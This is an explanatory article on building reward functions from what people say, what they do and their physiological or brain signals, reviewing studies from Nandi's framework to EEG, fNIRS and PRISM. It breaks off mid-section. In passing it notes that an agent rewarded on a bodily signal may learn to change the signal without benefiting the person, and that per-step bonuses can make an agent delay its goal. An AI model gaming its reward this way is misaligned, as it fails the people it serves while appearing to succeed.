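# Combining what people say, what they do and how their bodies respond into one reward function

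## What are the three kinds of evidence, and how does each become a reward function?

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation or course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries things out, receives these numbers, and gradually changes its behaviour to make their total as high as possible. The rule for chess is simple, with a point for a win and nothing for a loss. There is no such simple rule for a robot that helps around the house, because a good rule would have to reflect what the people there want, and they have never written that down. Researchers therefore try to infer the reward function from three kinds of evidence: what people say, what they do, and how their bodies respond.

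### States, rewards and returns

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard vocabulary. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough that what happens next depends only on it and on the next action. For the household robot, a state might record who is in the room, whether the lights are on and whether there is cake on the table. The program, or *agent*, observes the state, takes an *action* and lands in a new state. The reward function R attaches a number to each such step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards along the way:

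return = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

A state can therefore have a low reward and still be a good place to be. An hour in the dentist's chair is unpleasant but may prevent years of toothache. The reward covers only that hour, while the *value* of the state also includes everything likely to follow. This difference matters a good deal when someone tries to infer a reward from a person's facial expression.

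*Reward learning* tries to recover R from data about people. The usual method starts with an *observation model*, a formula for the probability that a person with a given reward function would produce a certain answer, choice or heartbeat. A computer then searches for the reward function that makes the observed data most probable. The search will return a reward function even if the formula misdescribes how people produce the data.

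### Liking, wanting and approving

A woman on a diet tells a friend in the afternoon that she wants no cake at tonight's party. At the party she eats two slices, and her face clearly shows enjoyment. Three kinds of evidence now bear on how good the state "at the party, eating cake" is for her. Her words are a *stated preference*, which counts against the cake. Her behaviour is a *revealed preference*, which is what her choices imply she wants under some assumption about how she chooses, and it counts in favour. Her expression is a *physiological signal*, a measurement of the body or brain (others are skin conductance, heart rate, gaze and EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp). It also counts in favour, but as evidence of enjoyment, and people can enjoy things they would never seek out.

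Nandi (2018), in *Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning*, proposed to treat these as evidence about three different things. The proposal came out of the AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams take up a research question in AI safety, and it distinguishes:

- *liking*, the pleasure a person feels
- *wanting*, whatever triggers her to act and makes her seek a thing out
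- *approving*, her judgement on reflection that a thing serves her goals or fits her picture of herself

Nandi gives an example for every combination.

| Example | Liked | Wanted | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | yes | yes | yes |
| Eating chocolate | yes | yes | no |
| Many hobbies | yes | no | yes |
| Eating foie gras | yes | no | no |
| Running, just before the runner's high | no | yes | yes |
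| A drug the addict no longer enjoys | no | yes | no |
| Working | no | no | yes |
| Torture | no | no | no |

Taken together, the examples support the claim that none of the three determines the other two. Nandi draws the stronger conclusion that the three are independent, which the examples don't establish. The three can still influence each other, and Nandi grants that approving of an activity may make it more pleasant.

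Two of the three, liking and wanting, come from laboratory research. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, divide reward into "liking", "wanting" and learning. "Liking" is the hedonic impact of a reward. "Wanting" is incentive salience, a pull towards a reward that a cue such as a smell can trigger and that needs no elaborate expectations. They keep the quotation marks to distinguish it from wanting in the everyday sense, which involves explicit goals. The dieter's craving at the sight of the cake is "wanting", whereas her wish to be thinner by June is the everyday kind. Approval is not among their components, and the nearest thing to it is probably that everyday, goal-directed desire.

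In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) still hold that the brain produces "wanting" and liking through separate mechanisms. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's opposing theory, in which the same specification of a goal explains both the motivation to get it and the emotion on getting it.

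### The 2018 design

Liking, wanting and approving are mostly hidden, so Nandi assigns each a proxy and turns each proxy into a reward function of its own.

To measure liking, researchers record people's facial expressions while they act in an environment with well-defined states. A classifier sorts the expressions, and a further step turns each class into a number. To measure wanting, researchers observe people acting in the same environment and apply *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the family of methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour. To measure approving, they ask people to give each state a number for how much they approve of it. This gives three reward functions over the same states, which the researchers then rescale to make them comparable. Nandi suggests two settings for this, a personal assistant that watches its owner in a living room and taxi drivers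 at work, whose recorded routes other researchers had already used for IRL.

The case for faces rests partly on taste experiments. Berridge and colleagues describe how sweet tastes make newborn babies, apes and rats lick their lips or stick out their tongues, while bitter tastes make them gape. They add that introspection can sometimes confuse people about how much they like something, in which case their immediate reaction may be more accurate. *wanting and liking*, a literature review from the 2023 AI Safety Camp, gives a related reason. An observer can often infer wanting from behaviour, but liking is private and needs an accompanying outward sign. However, a taxi driver also smiles because he has a customer, so his face is a less direct sign of liking than a baby's reaction to sugar.

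The best idea in the design is to collect all three kinds of evidence over the same states. Otherwise, a disagreement between the dieter's words and her facial expression might only mean that she was talking about cake in general but tasting a particular one. This is harder than it looks because the three measurements may be of different quantities even when they concern the same state.

The body can react to an event before it happens. *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) recorded the pulse of people driving a simulated car, and in the excerpt shown, one driver's pulse wave began to narrow before the car hit a wall. Such a reading is closer to the value of a state, which includes expected future rewards, than to its immediate reward. Approval ratings have the same problem, since a dieter who rates "on the sofa with cake" is probably thinking about what they will weigh tomorrow.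 IRL models the person as a planner and so tries to separate the immediate reward from later consequences. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two systems that handle this ambiguity differently. TAMER interprets human feedback as the long-run value of an action, while COACH interprets it as how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

When the dieter walks past the cake, approval has outweighed craving, and IRL infers a low reward for cake. The function Nandi labels "wanting" is therefore the net result of approval and craving. This fits Nandi's definition, in which wanting precedes every act, but it is no longer what neuroscientists call incentive salience. The kinds of evidence also cover different states, since people can rate a state they have never been in, while a camera records their faces only in states they actually visit.

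Nandi reports no experiment. The proposed next steps are a small questionnaire study, extracting and merging the reward functions, and testing whether a reinforcement learner that optimises the result behaves desirably. The post gives some formulas for merging, with invented numbers for a dieter, but no formula for the rescaling and no method for turning a class of expression into a number. Nandi also raises a problem without solving it. People may attend to liking over short periods and to approving over long ones, and if the functions need different discount factors, no single reward function can replace them unless time becomes part of the state.

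### From a rating to a reward

Nandi would use the number a person gives as the reward. That assumes the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, and there is no particular reason to believe this. Researchers who model people's choices, such as which transport to take, often use the *ordered logit* instead. *Attitudes and Latent Class Choice Models using Machine learning* (2023) explains that this is because each answer to an attitude question is one of a few ordered whole numbers.

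The model supposes that a person has a hidden value λ for the state, and that thresholds b₁ < b₂ < b₃ < b₄ cut the line of possible values into five bands. Some random noise shifts her value, and she reports the band in which it lands. *Ordinal Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Recommendation* (2020) writes the rule in this form:

log [ P(rating ≤ v) / P(rating > v) ] = b_v − λ

Suppose the thresholds are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2 and the dieter's hidden value for eating cake is −1. The model then gives a 27% chance that she answers 1, 35% for 2, 20% for 3, 13% for 4 and 5% for 5. Fitting the model means estimating the hidden values and the thresholds from many such answers.

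Adding 10 to every hidden value and every threshold changes none of these percentages, so ratings alone can't determine the *zero point*, where good ends and bad begins. They can't determine the *unit* either, because doubling the values, the thresholds and the spread of the noise also leaves the percentages unchanged. The analyst has to set both by convention, as *Perceived Advantage in Perspective* (2019) does when it fits five-point survey answers about electric cars. The usual convention fixes the spread of the noise, so reward is measured in units of the person's own inconsistency. Ratings do determine the *sign*, as long as people read the scale the right way round, because its labels show which end is good.

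*Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an ordered grade shows which of two outcomes is better, but not by how much. The ordered logit recovers the size of the gaps between states only because it assumes a particular shape for the noise.

*Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) asks people to rate single segments of behaviour, then rescales the predicted returns so that the worst segment in the data set gets 0 and the best gets 1. The zero and the unit therefore depend on which segments are in the set. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) treats the ratings as ordered grades and did better than the 2023 method in a study with human raters, despite high variability between raters. Some of that variability may come from people putting their thresholds between grades in different places. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses comparisons with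 degrees, such as "slightly better" or "much better", and learns the thresholds between degrees from data, whereas earlier methods set them by hand.

### From a choice to a reward

The standard model of choice makes the probability of an option proportional to an exponential of its reward:

P(option) = exp(β × reward of the option) / sum of the same expression over all options

Here β is the *rationality parameter*. If eating the cake has a reward one point higher than leaving it, a dieter with β = 0 chooses at random and eats it half the time. At β = 1 she eats it 73% of the time, and at β = 3, 95%. With two options and β set to 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Kaufmann and colleagues describe as the prevalent way to learn a reward function when people compare two courses of events. The same formula therefore also applies to one form of stated preference. For chains of decisions,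 IRL needs a version that contains the advantage of an action, which is how far the action's long-run value exceeds the average under the best policy.

Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so choices again don't determine the zero point. They don't determine the unit either unless β is known, because β = 2 with a gap of one point predicts the same choices as β = 1 with a gap of two. Analysts fix the sign by assuming that β is positive, because a person who reliably picked the option she considered worst would behave just like a person with the opposite tastes who picked the best. This assumption seems reasonable for most of life, but less obviously so for someone who is breaking a resolution.

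Chains of decisions bring a further ambiguity. Imagine a bonus of five points for entering the kitchen and a charge of five for leaving it, with small corrections for discounting. The bonus changes the reward function, but no route through the house gains or loses by it, so behaviour stays exactly the same. The general form of the trick is *potential shaping*:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

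where Φ can be any function of the state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that even with β known and unlimited data, noisily rational behaviour of this kind fixes the reward only up to potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the shaping result to work by Magnac and Thesmar in economics in 2002.

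This ambiguity is harmless for a robot that will act in the same house, because all of these reward functions lead to the same behaviour there. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to compare the inferred reward of "in the kitchen" with the person's approval rating of it, because the inferred number could be almost anything.

Nandi's design partly avoids this problem, apparently by accident, because its rewards depend only on the state. For such rewards, the lecture note gives an exact condition for recovering them up to a constant. A hidden bonus can go undetected only if, in every state, all available actions lead on average to the same amount of it. Where actions lead to sufficiently varied places, only a constant bonus meets this condition, so the reward is determined except for its zero point. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*,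 found that demonstrations of the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, also determine it up to a constant. Changing a person's discount factor is difficult, but observing her in a second kitchen is feasible.

### From a bodily signal to a reward

For signals the basic model is a straight line:

reading = constant + coefficient × latent state + noise

A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that the analyst infers from its indicators, such as stress inferred from heart rate and skin conductance. *Behavioral acceptance of automated vehicles* (2023) gives the general form, with several latent variables behind several indicators. The same algebra applies to bodily indicators such as pulse, although the paper uses none.

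This model leaves the latent state's zero point, unit and sign undetermined. Halving the coefficient and doubling the latent state leaves the predicted reading unchanged, as does reversing the sign of both. The usual remedy is to set one indicator's constant to 0 and its coefficient to 1, as *On-Demand Transit User Preference Analysis using Hybrid Choice Models* (2021) does. This makes the equations solvable but doesn't show whether more of the latent state is good for the person. People sometimes seek out states that might seem bad, such as fear on a roller coaster.

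McDuff and Kapoor turned a bodily signal into a reward in their driving study. Four people each drove through a simulated maze for about 20 minutes with an optical pulse sensor on one finger. The amplitude of the pulse shrinks when the body diverts blood away from the extremities, as it does in fear. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the amplitude from the view through the windscreen and used its output as the reward, with high amplitude as good. They based this choice of sign on their understanding of the "fight or flight" response; no driver had told them that he or she wanted to be calm. They set the unit by rescaling the amplitudes across a recording to run from 0 to 1. Two of the drivers said afterwards that the task was very stressful and two that it was a little stressful, but this rescaling removes that difference.

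### Why one source alone misleads

A machine that relies only on what people say will repeat their mistakes about themselves and miss what they would rather not say. In one of Nandi's examples, a friend says he doesn't want help but does, so a machine that relied on his answer would leave him to struggle.

From behaviour alone, IRL may infer that the dieter prefers to eat as much sugar as possible. More evenings of observation will make that conclusion firmer, because the choice model has no term for weak will and can explain frequent cake only by giving cake a high reward. This is *misspecification*, which means that the observation model is wrong about how people produce the data. Skalse and colleagues concede that their theorems assume there is no misspecification, although real demonstrations are rarely optimal or even noisily rational in the required sense.

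McDuff and Kapoor tested bodily signals as a reward by training their simulated car on three tasks: keeping up speed, covering distance and reaching a goal. The car learned faster from a suitable mix of the task reward and the driver's predicted pulse than from either alone. Learning from the pulse alone was probably slower because rewarding only the driver's calm does little to encourage progress on the task.

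Nandi argues for using several proxies because a machine with only one cannot easily detect when its reading is wrong, whereas a conflict between two warns of a possible error. Skalse and colleagues show that two sources together narrow down the reward further than either does alone if each rules out something the other leaves open, but most of the sources they studied have similar ambiguities when the environment stays fixed. Ratings, choices and signals all leave the zero point open, so combining them will not settle it. Combining them is more likely to settle the sign. A rating scale has a good end and a bad end, so an analyst who has ratings and pulse readings for the same states can use the ratings to find out whether a faster pulse means a higher or lower reward. That works if a single reward function lies behind both. If the dieter's rating reflects approval and her pulse reflects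 pleasure, the same procedure would record her enjoyment of the cake as distress.

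## What can bodily and brain signals say about reward?

McDuff and Kapoor relied on theory to decide that a high pulse amplitude was good for their drivers. Most later researchers have instead trained a *decoder*, a program that turns the raw signal into a more meaningful estimate, such as the probability that the person has just seen a mistake. How much researchers can learn about reward from this estimate depends on the signal, and at least as much on the decoder's training data.

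### Arousal and valence

Psychologists often describe feelings along two dimensions. *Valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and *arousal* is how strongly it stirs the person up. Terror and delight are both high in arousal but opposite in valence. A reward function needs valence above all, because it has to rank some states as better than others, but the easiest signals to record mostly track arousal. When the cake arrives at the party, the dieter's palms sweat a little and her heart speeds up, as they would if a wasp landed on her plate.

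| Signal | What it measures | Typical delay | Does it carry valence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Sweat on the palms or fingers | 1–3 seconds | Hardly; it tracks arousal |
| Heart rate and pulse | Speed of the heartbeat, blood flow to the finger | A few seconds | Very little |
| Facial expression | Movement of the facial muscles | Under a second | Yes, if the face moves and the person isn't being polite |
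| Gaze and pupil | Where the eyes rest, how wide the pupil is | A fraction of a second for gaze, about a second for the pupil | No; they track attention, effort and arousal |
| EEG | Electrical activity at the scalp | Milliseconds | Depends on which feature one extracts |
| fNIRS | Blood oxygen in the outer brain, using infrared light | 5–7 seconds | Not by itself |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen throughout the brain, in a scanner | About 5 seconds | Partly, in some regions |

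Skin conductance is one of the purest measures of arousal, so it doesn't show whether a person finds an experience good or bad, though choice modellers have found it useful in a virtual-reality travel experiment. The pulse amplitude used in *Visceral Machines* has much the same weakness, and that work is now mainly of historical interest as an early attempt to use a bodily signal as a reward.

Unlike the other signals that are easy to record, facial expressions can show whether a reaction is positive or negative, since a smile and a grimace look different. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded people's facial reactions and gestures while they watched an agent at work. They trained a neural network to use these reactions to predict facts about the task, such as the reward for what had just happened, and used the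 predictions to update the agent. The network learned which reactions were positive or negative from events whose rewards the researchers already knew, so the method needs a known reward function to start from.

The timing of a brain or bodily signal affects how it should be interpreted. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) played ten-second song excerpts to 30 people. Before each song, a recommender displayed a guess that the listener would like or dislike it, and afterwards the listener rated the song from 1 to 9. Weaker alpha and beta rhythms in the EEG during the music went with higher ratings. So did wider pupils, but only while the listener was looking at the recommendation, before the song had started. The wider pupils may therefore have reflected a state of mind that affected how the listener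 then heard the song, rather than a response to the song itself. Weaker alpha rhythms also commonly accompany attention, so the EEG result may partly reflect people paying more attention to music they like.

The relationship between fMRI signals and reward depends on the brain region. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, pooled 206 studies of how brain activity relates to the value people place on things. Activity tended to rise with value in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the ventral striatum, deep in the brain. In other regions, such as the anterior insula, studies found both increases and decreases in activity as value rose, which looks more like a response to anything important, good or bad.

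### Error-related potentials as a reward

An *error-related potential* is a brief pattern in the EEG that appears when a person notices a mistake, her own or someone else's. She doesn't have to press a button or say anything. It also comes closer to measuring valence than most signals do, because noticing a mistake is already a kind of judgement. Turning it into a reward takes four steps.

1. A person wearing an EEG cap watches a robot that sometimes makes mistakes. Researchers cut the recording into short windows and label each one "error" or "no error".
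2. They train a classifier to tell the two kinds of window apart.
3. While a new agent is learning, the classifier takes a window of EEG at each step and outputs p, the probability that the person saw an error.
4. The researchers convert p into a number, multiply it by a weight and add it to the reward the task already gives.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, use this formula:

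total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

With a weight α of 0.3, the agent loses 0.12 points when the classifier is 90% sure of an error and gains 0.12 when it is 90% sure there was none. When the estimated probability of an error, p, is 0.5, the agent neither gains nor loses points. Earlier the same year, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used 1 − p, which is never negative. The two versions differ by a constant half point per step, which doesn't change which behaviour is best in an episode of fixed length. But if reaching the goal ends the episode, a bonus for every step gives the agent a reason to delay reaching it.

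Both experiments trained a simulated robot arm to carry an object across a cluttered table. The task reward was *sparse*, meaning the arm gained points only for succeeding and lost points for collisions. In the July 2025 experiment, the success rate with this reward alone was still 0% late in training. It reached 39% with the EEG term added and 54% with a detailed hand-written reward for staying close to an ideal path. Kim and colleagues also tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and 0.7 gave the highest returns. The November experiment trained the arm for longer and found a different best weight.

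| Weight α on the EEG term | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (sparse task reward only) | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

At a weight of 0.5, the arm did worse than with no brain signal. Kim and colleagues suggest that a heavy weight amplifies the noise in the signal and makes the arm too cautious, and the arm did have the fewest collisions on average at that weight. However, all these figures have a very wide spread. At a weight of 0.3, the standard deviation of the success rate was 45 percentage points, close to the 48 it would be if every evaluation had ended in either complete success or complete failure, so differences of ten points between weights may well be due to chance.

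A bigger problem is that nobody watched the simulated arm. The EEG came from a public dataset that other researchers had recorded from 12 people watching a different robot. Kim and colleagues trained a decoder for each participant on the recordings of the other eleven, and in the July experiment accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%, with a few people only slightly above chance. They then replayed the recordings while the arm learned. Neither paper explains how a recorded brain response was matched to a movement that the person never saw. If a rule chose "error" recordings for bad movements, that rule had already evaluated the movements, and the EEG only added noise. Without such a rule, the signal was unrelated to what the arm was doing.

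The arm also improved with the weaker decoders, which Kim and colleagues count as a strength. It could instead mean that the content of the EEG mattered little, although returns were generally higher with better decoders. Training the arm with random values of p would have helped to settle this, but no such test is reported for either experiment. The experiments show that a simulated robot can learn from a noisy extra reward of this form, but not that a person's reactions taught it anything about what that person wants.

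### A brain response to a braking car

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) avoided the matching problem by training a model to predict the brain response from the scene. They had people drive in virtual reality behind a car that braked at unpredictable moments. They kept 20 of 32 recruits, excluding the rest for motion sickness or lack of engagement. They measured the P3, an EEG peak that occurs 300 to 500 milliseconds after an event and grows with surprise and effort. It was much larger when the drivers had to brake themselves than when an automatic system braked for them.

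The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict from images of the road whether a strong P3 would follow. Its predictions were 82% accurate, and using them removed the need for further EEG recordings. The simulated car's reward included this prediction with a weight of −1, along with −100 for a collision, −1 for standing still and a term for keeping a suitable distance.

On the emergency-braking task, the car trained with the brain term scored 79 out of 100, while the same learning algorithm without that term scored 16. A car that learned from human comparisons of video clips scored 66, and those comparisons took three people about ten hours. On a left-turn task, the scores were 57 with the brain term, 45 without it and 49 with human comparisons. Each method had five training runs, and the standard deviation on the braking task was 31 to 39 points. On that task, the improvement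 from adding the brain term looks real, but its advantage over human comparisons is uncertain.

It is harder to say what the brain signal contributed. A P3 has no valence, since people also show one when something unexpected and pleasant happens. Zhuang and colleagues chose the minus sign because they reasoned that a car should avoid situations that are demanding for a driver. That is sensible when the surprising event is nearly always a car braking in front, but it would be less so on a scenic road, where some surprises are pleasant. The network may also have learned little more than to recognise a braking car, in which case a simple hazard detector with the same negative weight could do as well. Their comparisons did not test this.

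### Blood flow in the forehead

fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy) uses a headband that shines infrared light through the forehead. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but it is slow. A robot arm can reach for a block, drop it and try again before the blood flow has responded to the first attempt.

For *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people while they watched or controlled a robot arm and two video games. In the watching condition, the program performed well until a random moment and then started making mistakes. A decoder used the fNIRS recordings to judge whether the behaviour was good or bad. Its average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 67% with two classes (chance was 50%) and 46% with three (chance was 33%). *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello,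 Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported 76.7% for two classes on what appear to be the same recordings, so the result depends a good deal on the analysis.

These figures come from decoders trained on other data from the same people. For a new person, the two-class scores ranged from 44% to 54% across the six conditions, which is no better than guessing. After the researchers adjusted the decoder with a fifth of that person's data, the average rose from about 49% to 55%. The decoder may have scored higher on familiar people because its windows overlapped. Each window lasted about five to seven seconds and started only one or two seconds after the last, so neighbouring windows contained mostly the same data. If some neighbours were in the training set and others in the test set, the decoder could score well without learning much that generalises.

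The 2025 studies did not train an agent. In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 21 of these people, all made during the robot task, to train a simulated arm. The arm learned partly from the recorded actions and the accompanying brain signals. Unlike in the two EEG experiments with robot arms, the signals came from people who had watched or steered the robot that performed those actions, although they had not watched or steered the simulated arm.

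The researchers used the decoder's output in three ways. Adding it to the reward made little or no difference. Using it to decide which experiences the robot should learn from more often helped a bit. Adding it to the robot's *Q-values*, its estimates of the long-run value of each action, helped most. When the researchers corrupted the decoder's output, performance fell back towards the baseline, so the gain depended on that output.

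Santaniello and colleagues suggest that Q-values work best because they influence behaviour most directly. A more basic reason may be that the decoder estimated whether an action was good, which depends on long-run value rather than immediate reward. Their learning algorithm also copes unusually well with sparse rewards, because it treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the block ended up. An extra reward therefore had less room to improve learning than in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, where the sparse-reward arm had learned almost nothing.

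The labels limit what the result can show about human preferences. The decoder learned from labels that compared the robot's behaviour with that of programs that already did the task nearly perfectly, not from what the participants thought of the robot. The researchers assume that the participants would agree with those programs, but acknowledge that they may not. In effect, the robot received noisy guidance from the programs through signals recorded at the participants' foreheads.

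### Gaze without eyes

In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) present GazeReward, which adds gaze data to the reward models that companies use to train language models. A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and it learns from pairs of responses in which people have chosen the one they prefer. GazeReward also gives the model up to five gaze features for each word, including how long readers look at it in total, how often their eyes stop on it and what share of readers look at it. The researchers report accuracy gains of over 10% in predicting which response people preferred.

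Existing programs predicted the gaze features from the text of the responses. No readers' eyes were tracked, because real recordings are expensive and raise privacy concerns. The predictions are based on the same words that the reward model already receives, so they can't contain any information about how a particular reader reacted. The gain probably comes from pointing the model to words that readers in general find difficult or important, which it would otherwise need more data to discover. This may be useful engineering, but it doesn't add a third kind of evidence about a person's preferences to what they say and do.

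Real gaze might be such evidence, but something else would still have to determine whether a long look counts for or against the text. A reader may linger over a sentence because it is fascinating or because it makes no sense. GazeReward learns the direction from the human choices in its training data, so a long look counts in whichever way best predicts stated preferences.

### Predicting choices from people who are not choosing

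Economists who want to know what people would choose sometimes have no choices to observe, for example because there is no market for the thing in question. They can use surveys, but people don't always do what they say they would do. Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel (2014), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices*, tested whether brain activity could be used instead. They had people look at snack foods in an fMRI scanner without making any decision, and afterwards offered them choices between the foods. They fitted a model that linked the brain responses to the choices and used it to predict choices involving new foods and choices by new groups of people. The predictions were accurate enough to show that the method is feasible, which is all the researchers claimed.

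Telpaz, Webb and Levy (2015), in *Using EEG to Predict Consumers' Future Choices*, used the same basic design with a much cheaper instrument. People wore an EEG cap while they looked at products one at a time, and later chose between pairs of them. The EEG predicted their choices better than chance.

In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned thirty people while they decided whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, predicted which projects would reach their funding goals on the internet weeks later, while the participants' own decisions did not. This is perhaps the best evidence that a brain signal can contain information about value that behaviour misses. But the study predicted what a crowd would do, and a robot built to serve the dieter needs information about her own values.

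All three studies measured success by how well they predicted people's choices. A model fitted to predict choices will therefore estimate wanting, and the better it predicts, the more closely it will reproduce the dieter's lapses.

### What the decoder learned from

The same difficulty affects decoders trained on questionnaires, which are attractive because a rating seems the most direct way to find out what a signal means. Suppose researchers record the dieter's EEG, ask her how much she enjoyed each food and train a decoder to predict her answers. A perfect decoder would output exactly those answers. It could estimate her rating when nobody has time to ask, but it couldn't reveal that her ratings are wrong, because training treated every departure from them as an error.

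In the experiment by Cheung and colleagues, listeners rated songs they liked about 0.8 points lower when the recommender had predicted "dislike", and rated songs they disliked about 0.5 points higher when it had predicted "like". A decoder trained on those ratings would have learned to predict the recommender's influence along with the listener's taste. Combining the decoded EEG with the ratings would then seem to give two sources in agreement, although the decoded EEG would largely be a copy of the ratings.

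A signal trained on something other than ratings is still a copy of its training target, whether that is people's choices, the known reward of a game or the verdict of a well-trained program. The alternative is to use theory to decide whether a response counts as good or bad, as McDuff and Kapoor did with the pulse and Zhuang and colleagues did with the P3. This makes the signal more independent of what people say and do, but then only the theory justifies the claim that it measures something good or bad. The approach seems most defensible where the theory is strong and the setting is narrow, as with drivers about to hit a wall.

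Bodily signals also vary between people. Some people sweat a great deal and others hardly at all, and the fNIRS results suggest that a decoder may need data from each new user before it works for them. This calibration can make signals comparable within one person, but it can't show whether the same change in blood flow means as much to one person as to another.

Bodily and brain signals also change for reasons unrelated to value. Sweat glands respond to a hot room. Cold narrows the blood vessels in the fingers, which reduces the amplitude of the pulse, so the system McDuff and Kapoor built would treat a driver with cold hands as frightened. Effort is a subtler confound because it often varies with the quality of what the person is watching. The P3 grows when a task demands more, and researchers commonly use fNIRS to measure mental workload. When a robot starts to fail, an observer may concentrate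 harder to work out what is going on. In the recordings by Santaniello and colleagues, the worst robot behaviour also included abrupt movements and thrown blocks, so the decoder may have been responding to effort or surprise instead of disapproval. Testing this requires varying these things separately, for instance with a robot that fails smoothly and one that succeeds in a startling way. A system rewarded on such a signal may also learn to change the signal without improving anything for the person.

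### What the EU forbids

Some of the most obvious uses of these signals are illegal in the European Union. Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits selling, deploying or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for systems intended for medical or safety reasons. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets this exception narrowly, so general monitoring of employees' stress, for example, does not count as safety. The Commission also limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines as data about physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, so the ban does not cover guessing someone's mood from the wording of an email.

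The Act's preamble lists happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, disgust, embarrassment, excitement, shame, contempt, satisfaction and amusement as examples of emotions, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The ban would therefore cover a warehouse robot whose reward came from the satisfaction on workers' faces, or a tutoring program that did the same with pupils, but not a camera that detects fatigue in lorry drivers. Error-related potentials are harder to classify. Noticing a mistake is not obviously an emotion, but a decoder that works by detecting surprise comes close to detecting a listed emotion.

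The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a university laboratory can still run experiments like these. The ban also doesn't cover homes, so a household robot could legally try to read the dieter's enjoyment from her face. But the Act classes emotion recognition outside the two settings where it is banned as high-risk, and requires whoever deploys such a system to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating.

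## How often do the sources disagree, and why?

Most of the evidence on disagreement compares what people say with what they do, because few researchers record bodily signals alongside both. How much the two disagree depends heavily on how researchers measure each one, and ratings of chatbots are the clearest example.

### Priorities and ratings in PRISM

PRISM is a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first used sliders to say how important it was to them that a language model be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then typed questions, saw answers from up to four models and rated each answer from 1 to 100. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested whether people who cared more about a quality also gave more credit to answers that had it. They used 29,347 of these ratings, given by 1,396 people to 21 models, and counted them as revealed preferences.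 The ratings are also stated preferences, but each concerned an answer in front of the participant and had a small consequence, because the conversation continued with the model the participant rated highest.

Chen and colleagues first measured each quality from the answer's text. For instance, they counted cautionary phrases as a sign of safety, and numbers and capitalised words as a sign of factual content. The weight a person puts on a quality is the number of rating points she adds when an answer has one standard deviation more of it. With the text measures, a person who said a quality was one standard deviation more important gave it a weight 0.09 points higher, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they then measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer, the difference was 0.93 points, clearly more than zero.

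The text measures failed largely because they didn't capture what people perceive. The number of cautionary phrases in an answer was almost unrelated to how safe it seemed to its reader, while longer answers seemed more factual. An analyst using only the text measures might have concluded that people don't know what they want.

The models' reputations are also an imperfect measure. Averaging over many raters reduces the noise, but the reputations overlap a great deal, because people who find a model helpful usually also find it factual and fluent. Still, when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the reputation for a different quality, the association vanished, and some of the original association remained after they removed the effect of general quality. So people's stated priorities are specifically related to what they reward, but only weakly. For comparison, an answer one standard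 deviation longer than its rivals got 5.6 more points, and the survey had no question about length.

People's comments about length were useful when they raised the subject themselves. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. The researchers learned little about the weight people gave length from the sliders for the seven abstract qualities, at least when they looked at how each person ranked those qualities.

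Chen and colleagues also tested whether personal information helps predict which of two answers a person will rate higher. They started with a *pooled* model, which learns one set of weights from everybody. It got 65.8% of pairs right.

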